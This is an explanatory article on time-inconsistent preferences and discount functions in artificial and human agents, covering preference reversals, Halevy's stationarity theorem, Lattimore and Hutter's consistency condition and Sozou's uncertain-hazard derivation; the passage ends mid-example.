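# Time-inconsistent preferences in artificial agents, and whether a rational agent must discount the future consistently

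## Discounting the future and how a preference reverses

An agent has time-inconsistent preferences if its ranking of options changes purely because time has passed. It might prefer one plan on Monday and another on Tuesday, even though it has learned nothing new and events have gone as it expected. Economists have studied such preferences since the 1950s, mostly to explain why people save too little or put off unpleasant jobs, and psychologists have looked for them in people and pigeons. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) argued in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that theorists of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system as capable as people across most tasks) had adopted economists' standard way of weighing the future, and with it the false assumption that a rational machine must have consistent preferences over time.

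### Weights on the future

Utility is a number that stands for how much an agent values an outcome. When outcomes arrive at different times, the agent needs some way of adding them up. The usual method multiplies the utility that arrives after a delay of t periods by a weight D(t) and sums the results:

U = D(0)u₀ + D(1)u₁ + D(2)u₂ + …

The rule D is the discount function. By convention D(0) is 1, and the weights normally fall as the delay grows. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) study artificial agents that choose actions to collect rewards. Their practical reason for letting the weights fall is that the unweighted rewards of an agent that may live forever can add up to infinity. An unweighted sum also treats a reward in the far future as equal to the same reward today, which may not be what anyone wants.

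Exponential discounting sets D(t) = δᵗ, with δ between 0 and 1, so each further period of delay multiplies the weight by δ. Computer scientists usually call it geometric discounting. It is the inverse of compound interest. Miller and Yampolskiy show that an agent that can borrow and lend freely at an interest rate i will discount money with δ = 1/(1+i), which is about 0.95 at 5 per cent.

Hyperbolic discounting sets D(t) = 1/(1+kt), where a larger k means a steeper fall. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on. The first day of waiting removes half the value, the second removes a third of what remains, and the third removes a quarter of what remains. These weights fall so slowly that their sum is infinite, so they don't solve the problem of infinite totals. Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising the denominator to a power slightly above one, which makes the sum finite.

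Quasi-hyperbolic discounting sets D(0) = 1 and D(t) = βδᵗ for every later period, with β between 0 and 1. It is exponential discounting with an extra penalty, β, on everything that is not immediate. Phelps and Pollak devised it in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the next. According to Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's review of the economic literature, *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (2002), Jon Elster first applied it to a single person in 1979, and David Laibson's work in the 1990s led to many more applications. The name is somewhat misleading because, as Rasmusen (2008) points out in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, the function is neither a hyperbola nor a special case of one. Economists like it because it is easier to calculate with than a hyperbola and has similar effects.

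### 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday

Miller and Yampolskiy give a simple example. On Monday, an agent knows that on Tuesday it will have a choice between 16 units of utility immediately and 30 on Wednesday. The agent discounts hyperbolically, weighting utility t days away by 1/(1+t).

On Monday the 16 is one day off and counts for 16/2 = 8. The 30 is two days off and counts for 30/3 = 10, so the agent hopes that on Tuesday it will wait for the 30. On Tuesday the 16 is immediate and counts in full, while the 30 is one day off and counts for 30/2 = 15, so the agent takes the 16. The amounts and dates haven't changed, and the agent knew all of them on Monday. Economists call this kind of switch a preference reversal.

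The table runs the same choice through other discount functions.

| Discounting | Weights at 0, 1 and 2 days | On Monday (16 against 30) | On Tuesday (16 against 30) | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 8 against 10: wait | 16 against 15: take 16 | Yes |
| Exponential, δ = 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 8 against 7.5: take 16 | 16 against 15: take 16 | No |
| Exponential, δ = 0.6 | 1, 0.6, 0.36 | 9.6 against 10.8: wait | 16 against 18: wait | No |
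| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 8 against 15: wait | 16 against 15: take 16 | Yes |

The two exponential agents differ on whether 30 is worth a day's wait, but each makes the same choice on Monday and Tuesday. The one with δ = 0.5 is less patient, and it is impatient on both days. Rasmusen warns against confusing impatience with reversal, and the table supports the distinction. On Tuesday this agent compares 16 with 15, just as the hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic agents do. They differ in how they weighted the second day of delay on Monday. For the exponential agent, the second day reduced the weight by the same proportion as the first. For the hyperbolic agent it reduced the weight by a smaller proportion, and for the quasi-hyperbolic agent it left the weight unchanged.

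A line of algebra shows why no exponential agent can reverse. Suppose X arrives after t periods and a larger reward Y arrives d periods after that. The agent prefers X when

δᵗX > δᵗ⁺ᵈY.

Both sides contain the factor δᵗ, and dividing it out leaves X > δᵈY. This condition doesn't depend on the delay t, so the answer is the same whether the rewards are a year away or a minute away. In the example, the condition on both days is 16 > 30δ, which holds when δ is below about 0.53.

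Under hyperbolic discounting nothing cancels. The agent prefers X when

X/(1+kt) > Y/(1+kt+kd),

and t stays in the condition. When t is large the two denominators are nearly equal and the larger reward wins. As t shrinks, the gap of d periods makes up more and more of the total delay to Y, and the smaller reward may overtake. Setting the two sides equal gives the moment of the switch, t = Xd/(Y−X) − 1/k. For 16 and 30, a day apart, with k = 1, this comes to one seventh of a day. If the weights apply to fractions of a day as well as to whole days, the agent means to wait until about three and a half hours before the 16 falls due, when both rewards are worth 14 to it, and after that it means to take the 16. If the formula gives a negative number, the moment never comes and the agent waits as it planned. A hyperbolic agent therefore reverses on some pairs of rewards and not on others.

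### Samuelson's model and Strotz's problem

Paul Samuelson's five-page article of 1937 made exponential discounting the standard. Earlier economists had explained saving and spending by a mixture of motives. In 1834, John Rae listed the wish to leave an inheritance, the capacity for self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the excitement of immediate pleasure. Samuelson's model, which economists call discounted utility, combined all of these into one number, the discount rate ρ, with δ = 1/(1+ρ).

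Samuelson's aim was to measure utility, not to found a theory of choice over time, as Fievet (2021) shows in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*. He wanted to observe how a person spreads a sum of money over a period and infer how much each further unit of income is worth to them. The calculation needed some assumption about how people weigh later satisfactions, and a constant discount rate made it tractable. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone maximises a discounted sum of this kind, and he disavowed any link between his "utility" and welfare. Economists adopted the model anyway, both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for public policy. Frederick and colleagues attribute this to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula, since no empirical research had shown it to be valid.

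Miller and Yampolskiy quote another of Samuelson's remarks about arbitrariness to support their claim that rationality does not require the exponential form. The point is fair, but the "completely arbitrary" passage criticizes more than the constant discount rate, which was one of several assumptions made for convenience. Samuelson's complaint there was that the model makes satisfaction at each instant depend only on consumption at that instant, and has people add up the discounted results.

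Near the end of the article, Samuelson also noticed that, in his equations, a person who restarts their discounting at each new moment will still make the decisions they would have made at the start, because the common factor again cancels. He introduced this as "a less important point".

The main question in Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) is whether a person with a fixed stock to consume over some period will keep to the plan he judges best today if he is free to reconsider it later. Strotz concluded that he generally will not, even if everything he expected comes true. The result depends on whether he weights a future pleasure by its date or by how far off it is. Strotz's example was a glass of champagne next 26 September. If the person gives it a certain weight because that day is his birthday, the weight stays the same as the day approaches.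 If he gives it that weight because the day is so many months away, the weight will change, and probably grow. Strotz showed that when weights depend on delay, only a constant discount rate guarantees that later choices confirm the plan. He saw "no reason why an individual should have such a special discount function".

The online survey *Varying Time Preference* traces the argument to Frank Ramsey, who held in 1928 that a person who discounts his future utility at anything but a constant rate will change his plans as the future gets closer. Strotz, writing later, believed that he was the first to analyse the problem.

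### The evidence from people

The earliest evidence that people do not discount at a constant rate was indirect. In 1981 Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would need in a month, in a year or in ten years to make it as good as $15 now. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100. An exponential discounter who needs $20 after a month gives a one-month delay a weight of 0.75. Over twelve months that compounds to about 0.03, so this person would need about $470 after a year. Frederick and colleagues express the same answers as annual discount rates of 345 per cent over the month, 120 per cent over the year and 19 per cent over the decade. Curve-fitting supports the same conclusion. In *Discounting of delayed rewards*, Myerson and Green (1995) fitted curves to young adults' choices between hypothetical sums available at once or after a delay, and found that hyperbola-like curves described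 individuals better than exponential ones.

A more direct test keeps the time between two rewards fixed and moves both nearer or further off. Leonard Green and colleagues did this in 1994. In one of their comparisons, described in the online textbook chapter *Exponential discounting anomalies*, people chose between $20 now and $50 in three months, and then between $20 in a week and $50 in three months and a week. An exponential discounter must make the same choice both times, because the extra week reduces the value of both rewards by the same proportion. Kirby and Herrnstein (1995) similarly varied the delays to both rewards in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, and 34 of their 36 subjects switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as the delays shrank.

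The standard example is a person who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but would rather have $100 now than $110 tomorrow. Weights of 1/(1+t), with t in days, produce this pattern, and the preference switches nine days before the $100 is due. Lattimore and Hutter say that many people state one preference and reverse it thirty days later, which goes further than the experiments do. Frederick and colleagues note that subjects in the studies they review held both preferences at the same time; nobody checked a month later whether they had changed their minds. Inferring a later reversal from these preferences is a short step, but it assumes that a person's discount function will look the same in a month, measured from the new present.

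Results like Thaler's may also arise because people discount more in total when a period is divided into shorter ones. In 2001 Daniel Read elicited discount rates for a 24-month period and for the three eight-month periods that make it up. The three eight-month rates were about equal, with no sign of a decline for later periods, but compounded they gave more discounting than people applied to the 24 months as a whole. If dividing the period causes the extra discounting, high rates over short delays need not mean a hyperbolic discount function. This explanation applies less well to experiments like Kirby and Herrnstein's, where the length of the gap stays the same and only its distance changes. The evidence that people's stated preferences reverse with delay therefore looks fairly strong, but the evidence that a hyperbola correctly describes why is weaker.

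None of this settles whether an agent whose preferences reverse is irrational or only disagrees with itself. Frederick and colleagues observe that people shown their departures from the discounted-utility model generally do not regard them as mistakes, though the cases they discuss in detail concern dinners and wages, not reversals. Strotz found "nothing patently irrational" in a person at odds with himself over time, and Miller and Yampolskiy compare the agent on two different days to two people with different tastes, neither of whom need be irrational. A "self" here means the agent at one moment, with the preferences it has then. Monday's self prefers 10 to 8, Tuesday's self prefers 16 to 15, and both have calculated correctly. But two people with different tastes can usually choose separately, while these two selves must share a single choice, and by Monday's valuation Tuesday's self gives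 up a fifth of what the agent could have had.

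## What time consistency means and which discount functions have it

An agent has time-consistent preferences if the plan that is best now is still best when the time comes to carry it out. The plan has to give an action for every situation the agent may reach. Computer scientists call such a plan a policy. For example, "take the train, or the bus if the train doesn't come" is a policy, and an agent that takes the bus because the train didn't come is still following it.

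Thinking in terms of policies distinguishes preference reversals from ordinary changes of mind. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can buy a gym membership (worth −1), exercise one step later (−16), and enjoy the benefits one step after that (30). Instead of buying or exercising, it can go home, which is worth 0. If the agent weights rewards t steps away by 1/(1+t), the full plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it buys the membership. At the next step, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

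An agent that instead went home because it had hurt its knee would not be departing from its plan, since "go home if injured" could have been part of the best policy from the start. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe a time-inconsistent agent as one that takes the action it planned, observes what it planned for, and still changes its mind about what to do next. This definition can be hard to apply because an observer seldom knows what an agent has learned between one choice and the next.

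### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Economists have often confused time consistency with two other properties. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, defines all three for choices between two dated rewards.

- Preferences are stationary if postponing both rewards by the same amount never changes how the agent ranks them today.
- Preferences are time-invariant if the agent gives the same weight to the same delay at every date, so that it feels about a day's wait on Tuesday exactly as it felt about a day's wait on Monday.
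- Preferences are time-consistent if the agent ranks two rewards on fixed dates in the same way whenever it considers them.

Stationarity concerns the agent's preferences on a single day, while time invariance and time consistency both compare its preferences on different days. Tjalling Koopmans introduced stationarity in 1960. In a later paper, quoted in Millner and Heal's *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (2018), he and his co-authors warned that their postulates concerned "only one ordering, namely that guiding decisions to be taken in the present".

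Three questions are enough to tell the properties apart. The table shows the answers for four agents, using the rewards of 16 and 30 from the earlier example.

| Agent | On Monday: 16 on Monday or 30 on Tuesday? | On Monday: 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday? | On Tuesday: 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday? | Properties it has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.6 | 16 against 18: wait | 9.6 against 10.8: wait | 16 against 18: wait | All three |
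| Hyperbolic, weights 1/(1+t) by delay | 16 against 15: take 16 | 8 against 10: wait | 16 against 15: take 16 | Time invariance only |
| Exponential, but δ drops from 0.6 on Monday to 0.5 on Tuesday | 16 against 18: wait | 9.6 against 10.8: wait | 16 against 15: take 16 | Stationarity only |
| Fixed weights of 1 for Monday, 1/2 for Tuesday and 1/3 for Wednesday | 16 against 15: take 16 | 8 against 10: wait | 8 against 10: wait | Time consistency only |

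A stationary agent gives the same answer to both of Monday's questions. A time-invariant agent gives the same answer on Monday and Tuesday when the 16 is immediate. A time-consistent agent gives the same answer on both days when choosing between the Tuesday and Wednesday rewards. Each property makes a different pair of the three answers equal, so any two of the properties imply the third.

Halevy's general proof uses the same kind of substitution. Suppose that on Monday an agent prefers 16 on Tuesday to 30 on Wednesday. If it is time-invariant, then on Tuesday it will prefer 16 on Wednesday to 30 on Thursday. If it is also stationary, bringing both rewards a day closer doesn't change its preference, so on Tuesday it still prefers 16 on Tuesday to 30 on Wednesday, as time consistency requires. The proofs of the other two cases are similar.

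An agent therefore can't fail exactly one of the three. If it isn't stationary, it must also violate time invariance or time consistency, but knowing that it isn't stationary doesn't tell us which. So we can infer a later reversal from answers given on a single day only if we assume time invariance. Halevy points out that most of the literature had made this assumption without saying so.

Halevy tested it himself with 117 first-year economics students in Vancouver. They chose between $100 immediately and sums from $99 to $110 a week later, and between $100 in four weeks and the same range of sums in five. Four weeks afterwards, they chose again between $100 immediately and a sum a week later. He recorded the amount at which each student switched to the later payment. Forty-one students switched at the same amount every time and so had all three properties. Another 15 were only time-consistent,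 25 were only stationary, 12 were only time-invariant, and 24 had none of the three. In total, 56 students, or 48 per cent, were time-consistent.

The hyperbolic agent in the table belongs with the 12. Only 3 of those 12 were more impatient about an immediate $100 than about a postponed one, as hyperbolic discounting requires. A test on the first day alone would also have missed the 25 students who gave stationary answers that day and changed them later.

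These counts treat any difference in the switching amount as a failure, so they include students who were only slightly careless. Allowing a difference of one dollar raises the time-consistent share to 60 per cent. Some of the remaining changes may not be preference reversals. Twenty-five students took every immediate payment in at least one of the two sessions, and only 4 of them were time-invariant. Halevy suspects that many were short of cash. A student who unexpectedly runs out of money in week four has learned something new, and a good policy might have allowed for it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people's patience varies from month to month than that they discount hyperbolically.

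The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that the theorem is as uncontroversial as it looks. His *Time consistency and stationarity* describes a person who likes an occasional glass of wine. He had none yesterday and expects none tomorrow, but knows that he will have some in nine days. He wants wine today but not in ten days. His preferences violate stationarity, yet his present and future selves agree that he should have no wine on day ten. According to Schwarz, this is because the value of wine on a given day depends on what the person drinks on the days around it, which Halevy's definitions leave out.

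Millner and Heal extend the definitions to whole consumption streams and the history before them, and any two properties still imply the third. Their version of time invariance requires that past consumption not affect what the agent now wants. The wine drinker fails that condition, so he is not a counterexample to the theorem. But he does show that an agent can fail time invariance without any change in its underlying tastes, which makes time invariance a more demanding assumption than it sounds.

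### The condition for consistency

The agents in the table could each behave differently on different days, and a general result has to allow for that. In *General Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) let an agent use a completely different set of weights at each time. At time s, the agent gives weight w(s, t) to a reward at time t. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. Lattimore and Hutter call the weights time-consistent if, in every environment, the same policies are best under the weights the agent uses at every time s.

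Their theorem is that this happens exactly when, for each time s, there is a positive number c(s) such that

w(s, t) = c(s) × w(1, t) for every date t from s onwards.

As the agent gets older, it may scale its weights up or down, as long as their proportions stay the same. Weights on past dates don't matter, since the agent can't affect rewards it has already received.

Proportional weights are enough for time consistency. Multiplying every weight by 3 multiplies the value of every policy by 3, so the best policy stays the same.

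Lattimore and Hutter use an environment with a single choice to show that time consistency requires the weights used at different times to be proportional. The agent can have a reward of r at date t₁ or a reward of 1 at a later date t₂. At time 1 it prefers the earlier reward if r × w(1, t₁) is more than w(1, t₂), or equivalently if r is more than w(1, t₂)/w(1, t₁). At time s it prefers the earlier reward if r is more than w(s, t₂)/w(s, t₁). If the weights at the two times are not proportional, these ratios differ for some pair of dates. If r is then halfway between the two ratios, the agent prefers the earlier reward at one time and the later reward at the other.

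The ratios only make sense when the weights are above zero, so the proof first deals with weights of zero. Suppose the agent gives date t a positive weight at time 1 and no weight at time s, and has a choice between nothing and a reward of 1 at t. At time 1 it wants the reward, and at time s it is indifferent, so different policies count as best at the two times. Consistent weights must therefore be zero at the same dates. Lattimore and Hutter's earlier proof, from 2011, relies on indifference throughout. They pick two rewards between which the agent is exactly indifferent at time 1. A consistent agent must still be indifferent at time s, so the ratios must be equal.

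The proof also shows how to detect an inconsistent agent. On Monday, the hyperbolic agent with weights 1/(1+t) gives Wednesday two thirds of the weight it gives Tuesday. On Tuesday, it gives Wednesday only half the weight of Tuesday. If the Wednesday reward is 30, then any Tuesday reward between 15 and 20, such as 16, will make the agent prefer the Wednesday reward on Monday and the Tuesday reward on Tuesday. With a Tuesday reward of 14 or 21, the agent's preference would not change.

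So an agent with inconsistent weights may go a long time without a reversal. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) simulated agents that could collect 4 points at any step or work for six steps towards 1,000. They compared each action with the plan the agent had made one step before. Exponential agents never departed from that plan at any of the ten discount factors tried. Hyperbolic agents departed from it at only one of eleven settings, but at that setting they did so at all 200 steps. Each time, the agent took the 4 points and planned to start working towards the 1,000 at the next step.

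### Exponential discounting as a special case

Strotz distinguished between weighting a pleasure by how far off it is, which is delay-based discounting, and weighting it by its date, which is date-based discounting. Lattimore and Hutter call delay-based discounting "sliding" because the whole set of weights slides forward as time passes. Date-based weights are attached to fixed dates or to the agent's age, and do not move.

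For delay-based discounting, Strotz's result follows from the theorem in a few lines. Let D(n) be the weight at a delay of n periods, with D(0) = 1. At time 1, a reward at date t is t − 1 periods away and has weight D(t − 1). At time 2 the same reward is t − 2 periods away and has weight D(t − 2). If the agent is consistent, there is a constant c such that

D(t − 2) = c × D(t − 1) for every t from 2 onwards.

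If we write δ for 1/c and n for t − 2, this becomes D(n + 1) = δ × D(n), so D(n) = δⁿ, which is exponential discounting. The limiting case δ = 1, where the agent does not discount, is also consistent. The derivation compares only two adjacent times, so an agent that discounts by delay but not exponentially must have inconsistent preferences from one period to the next.

Date-based weights are consistent whatever their shape. If an agent starts with any list of weights at time 1 and keeps using it at every later time, the weights it uses at different times are proportional, with a constant of 1. Lattimore and Hutter note that every consistent discount function arises this way, apart from scaling.

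The table applies the theorem to six discount functions. Its third column gives the weight of a later date t₂ relative to an earlier date t₁. If that ratio depends on s, the time at which the agent makes the comparison, the agent can reverse its preference.

| Discounting | Weight at time s on date t | Weight of t₂ relative to t₁ | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed look-ahead of H periods | 1 if t − s < H, otherwise 0 | Jumps from 0 to 1 when t₂ comes into view | No |
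| Fixed lifetime ending at m | 1 if t < m, otherwise 0 | The same at every s | Yes |
| Exponential | δᵗ⁻ˢ | δ to the power t₂ − t₁ | Yes |
| Hyperbolic by delay | 1/(1 + k(t − s)) | (1 + k(t₁ − s))/(1 + k(t₂ − s)), which falls as t₁ approaches | No |
| Hyperbolic by date | (1 + ks)/(1 + kt) | (1 + kt₁)/(1 + kt₂) | Yes |
| Power of age | 1/tᵖ, with p > 1 | (t₁/t₂)ᵖ | Yes |

An agent with a fixed look-ahead and one with a fixed lifetime both count every reward in full up to some cut-off and ignore the rest. The fixed-lifetime agent's cut-off is a set date, such as the day it retires, while the look-ahead agent's cut-off moves forward as time passes. With a look-ahead of two days, including the current day, the agent on Monday counts the 16 on Tuesday but not the 30 on Wednesday, so it prefers the 16. On Tuesday it counts both and waits for the 30. Its preference reverses towards patience, whereas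 the hyperbolic agent's reverses towards impatience, so time inconsistency covers more than giving in to temptation.

Lattimore and Hutter observe that game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead discount in this way. They think serious reversals are rare in such programs, presumably because few strategic games have a reward structure that would cause them. The fixed-lifetime agent avoids the problem altogether, but its designer must know in advance how long the agent will last.

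Power discounting has no cut-off to choose. Its weights fall with the agent's age, counted from 1, and the agent becomes more far-sighted as it ages. With p = 2, an agent aged 10 gives a reward at age 20 a quarter of the weight of an immediate one, and an agent aged 1,000 does the same for a reward at age 2,000. Lattimore and Hutter see this growing horizon as useful in practice because it preserves the agent's reason to explore. An exponential agent has little reason to explore beyond a certain point, because the benefits of what it might learn come too late to count for much. A power-discounting agent discounts the same delay differently at different ages, which Samuelson's model doesn't allow, but it has no reason to abandon a plan.

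Hyperbolic discounting appears twice in the table because the same curve can start from the present or from a fixed date. Strulik and Trimborn (2018), in *Hyperbolic Discounting Can Be Good For Your Health*, used the fixed-date form to model the lifetime spending of an average American man from the age of 20. They compared him with an exponential discounter, setting the rates so that both men gave the same present value to a constant lifelong income. In the model, the hyperbolic man saves more, spends more on his health and lives about four years longer, because he gives old age relatively more weight and never revises his plan. The four-year figure depends on the model and on how they matched the two men. But the comparison separates the curve's shape from its starting point, two things that writers on health often treat as one. A hyperbolic curve does not by itself make people neglect their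 future health, and the usual explanation of broken resolutions works only if the curve moves with the present.

A group must also choose whether to base its weights on delay or on date. Millner and Heal consider a group whose members are each exponential but differ in patience. Suppose one member has δ = 0.9 and the other has δ = 0.5, and every day the group averages their weights for each delay. Its weights at delays of zero, one and two days are then 1, 0.7 and 0.53. If the group is offered 73 tomorrow or 100 the day after, it values the two at 51.1 and 53 today and decides to wait for the 100. Tomorrow it values them at 73 and 70 and takes the 73, so the group is inconsistent even though both members are consistent.

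Millner and Heal show that a group can listen to more than one such member and still be consistent, which economists had concluded was impossible. It can do this if each member's share of influence changes over time in proportion to that member's δ raised to the number of days elapsed. On the second day the shares are 9 to 5, the group values a day's wait at about 0.757, and it sticks with the 100. After ten days the patient member has 99.7 per cent of the influence. Such a group behaves as if time had a fixed origin. Consistency alone gives the impatient member no reason to accept this arrangement.

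### The claim that only exponential discounting is consistent

Many papers state without qualification that only exponential discounting is consistent. Skalse and Abate do so, and Miller and Yampolskiy write that almost all other types lead to inconsistent preferences. Both statements are correct for delay-based discounting. Skalse and Abate define a discount function as a function of the number of steps from wherever the agent starts counting, and they test consistency by shifting that function in time, so their test doesn't cover date-based weights. Strotz's theorem also covered only delay-based weights, and Strulik and Trimborn trace the wider confusion to later writers who repeated his conclusion without that condition.

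Miller and Yampolskiy supply a counterexample to the broad reading of their claim. They suggest that an agent with weights 1/(1+t), where t is the delay until a reward, could make itself consistent by changing them to 1/(1+t+m), where m is the time since the change. Since t + m is the date of the reward counted from the moment of the change, the agent still discounts hyperbolically, but from that fixed moment instead of from the present.

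The missing condition also affects how common we should expect inconsistency to be. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an AGI whose utility function emerged unpredictably would almost certainly be inconsistent, since most ways of discounting are. Exponential functions are indeed a tiny minority of delay-based functions. But if the process produced weights on dates, or a utility function with no separate discounting, the agent would automatically be consistent. To decide between these possibilities, we need some account of how the agent came to value the future, which we can't get from counting functions.

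### Why reversals need a moving present

Every inconsistent agent so far values the same reward on the same date differently, relative to other rewards, depending on when it does the valuing. The hyperbolic and look-ahead agents do this because they measure time from the present, which keeps moving. The agent whose δ dropped on Tuesday does it because its weights themselves depend on the day it does the valuing. An agent that doesn't do this cannot reverse its preferences, even if its values are too complicated for a list of weights.

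Suppose an agent has a utility function over whole dated histories, which record everything that happens and when, in both the past and the future. Such a function can favour early rewards over late ones, or champagne on a birthday over champagne the day after. It can also represent the wine drinker's dislike of drinking two days in a row. The agent chooses policies by their expected utility and revises its probabilities in the standard way as it learns.

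The agent's best policy at the start remains best in every situation the agent had any chance of reaching. The policy's expected utility at the start is a sum over all the situations it may lead to, with each one's expected utility multiplied by its probability. If a different continuation were better in a situation the agent had some chance of reaching, substituting it would have raised the sum, so the original policy would not have been the best. The agent may do something on Wednesday that it thought unlikely on Monday, but only because it has learned which situation it is in.

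The argument relies on expected utility as well as fixed values. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) lists mean-variance preferences, which reward a high average and penalise spread, as another source of inconsistency. Suppose an agent scores a gamble by its mean minus one twentieth of its variance. A coin toss pays 20 on heads. On tails, the agent may take 4 for certain or toss again for 10 or nothing. Before the first toss, planning to toss again scores 9.06 and planning to take the 4 scores 8.8. Once the coin has landed tails, tossing again scores only 3.75, so the agent takes the 4 instead.

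This agent doesn't discount at all, and its plan covered tails. It reverses because it recalculates the variance over the outcomes that are still possible, which no longer include the 20 it might have won. If it kept scoring whole policies from its position before the first toss, it would keep to the plan. Here too, the agent evaluates its options from a new point in time, although its weights on dates stay fixed.

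## Sound reasons for discounting at a rate that is not constant

An agent can have good reasons to use discount weights that are not exponential. It may not know how risky it is to wait, or it may be a group whose members differ in patience. Whether its preferences reverse depends on how its weights change as time passes.

### An unknown hazard rate

A promised reward may never arrive, because the person who promised it may default or the agent may die first. *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) explains that an agent with a 60 per cent chance of getting a reward should value it at 60 per cent of what it would be worth now. The probability that a reward survives a delay can therefore serve as the agent's discount function.

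The hazard rate, λ, is the chance of loss per period. If λ is constant and the agent knows it, the reward survives t days with probability e^(−λt). Each further day multiplies that probability by e^(−λ), so the agent discounts exponentially with a daily discount factor of δ = e^(−λ).

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, asked what happens if the hazard rate is constant but the agent doesn't know what it is. Suppose the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which makes low hazards more likely than high ones. The probability density at each λ is then (1/k)e^(−λ/k). To get the weight at a delay of t, the agent multiplies the chance of survival under each hazard rate by the density of that rate, and sums over all of them:

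D(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt),

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. The result is exactly the hyperbolic discount function. It falls steeply at first because the hazard may be high. At long delays it falls slowly, because a reward that survives so long probably had a low hazard all along. Other beliefs give other curves. A gamma distribution, for instance, raises the denominator to a power.

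Miller and Yampolskiy cite Sozou for the conditions under which hyperbolic discounting can arise in humans. His argument justifies hyperbolic discounting on the first day but not a later reversal of preference, because an agent that waits and loses nothing has evidence that the hazard is lower than it first estimated.

Suppose the agent reaches time s with the reward still available. High hazards now look less likely, since they would probably have destroyed the reward already. Bayes' rule multiplies the density at each λ by e^(−λs), the chance of surviving to s under that hazard. The new density is proportional to e^(−λ(1/k + s)), which is again an exponential distribution, but with the lower mean k/(1+ks). The reward at date t is now t − s away, so its weight is

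1 / (1 + k(t − s)/(1 + ks)) = (1 + ks)/(1 + kt).

This is the original weight multiplied by 1 + ks. The multiplier is the same for every date, so by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem the agent's preferences are time-consistent. The same holds for any prior beliefs about a constant hazard, because an agent that survives to s divides every remaining weight by the probability of having survived that long, which leaves the weights in the same proportions.

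With k = 1, the agent on Monday values the reward of 16 on Tuesday at 8 units and the reward of 30 on Wednesday at 10, as the hyperbolic agent in the earlier example did. On Tuesday, if neither reward has been lost, the weight on Wednesday is 2/3, so the agent values the later reward at 20 and waits for it instead of taking the 16.

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, conclude that Sozou's model cannot explain the reversals economists care about. Their example is a person who decides in February to do a seven-hour tax return on 1 April rather than an eight-hour one on 15 April, and then postpones it as 1 April approaches. They argue that under Sozou's model she should instead be even more determined not to postpone, because her estimate of the hazard should have fallen by then.

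They are right that there is no reversal, but the second part of the argument seems too strong. The agent does become more patient about waiting a day from now, since it gives the next day a weight of 1/2 on Monday and 2/3 on Tuesday. But on Monday it already gave Wednesday 2/3 of Tuesday's weight, because the wait from Tuesday to Wednesday only matters if the rewards survive until Tuesday. The strength of its preference between the two dates therefore doesn't change.

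### What would produce a real reversal

The reversal does not return if the hazard rate is redrawn independently every day and the agent knows this, even though it can no longer learn from having survived. It should already allow for the daily redrawing on Monday. With k = 1, it has a 1/2 chance of surviving each day, and so a 1/4 chance of surviving two. These are the weights of the exponential agent with δ = 0.5, which takes the 16 on both days.

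| The agent's beliefs about the hazard | On Monday | On Tuesday | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unknown hazard, with beliefs updated after each day survived | 8 against 10: wait | 16 against 20: wait | No |
| A new hazard every day, independent of the last | 8 against 7.5: take 16 | 16 against 15: take 16 | No |
| One unknown hazard, with beliefs reset to the original prior every day | 8 against 10: wait | 16 against 15: take 16 | Yes |

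To reverse its preference, the agent must treat the hazard as lasting when it looks ahead on Monday, then ignore on Tuesday what Monday's survival showed, which is a mistake about evidence. An agent could also return to its original beliefs for a good reason. If a stranger unexpectedly took over the debt on Tuesday, for example, the agent would have learned something new, and its change of mind would not be a preference reversal.

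Some evidence suggests that uncertainty of this kind contributes to human discounting. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* reports that people's estimates of their chance of receiving a delayed reward fell hyperbolically with the delay, and that people whose estimates fell faster discounted more. The correlation fits Sozou's account, although impatient people might just be more pessimistic about promises. It also doesn't show whether people revise their estimates as they wait, which determines whether they reverse their preferences.

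Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation relies on uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. They imagine a blackbird that can watch only one of two fruit bushes. Either bush may ripen early, and crows may eat the fruit first. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose crows have a one in five chance of taking the fruit each day. The raspberries are worth 20 and will be ripe by day 2, with a one in five chance of ripening on day 1. The blackberries are worth 25 and will be ripe by day 4, with a one in five chance of ripening on each of the three days before. At the start, waiting for the raspberries is worth 13.4 and waiting for the blackberries 13.9, so the bird watches the blackberries.

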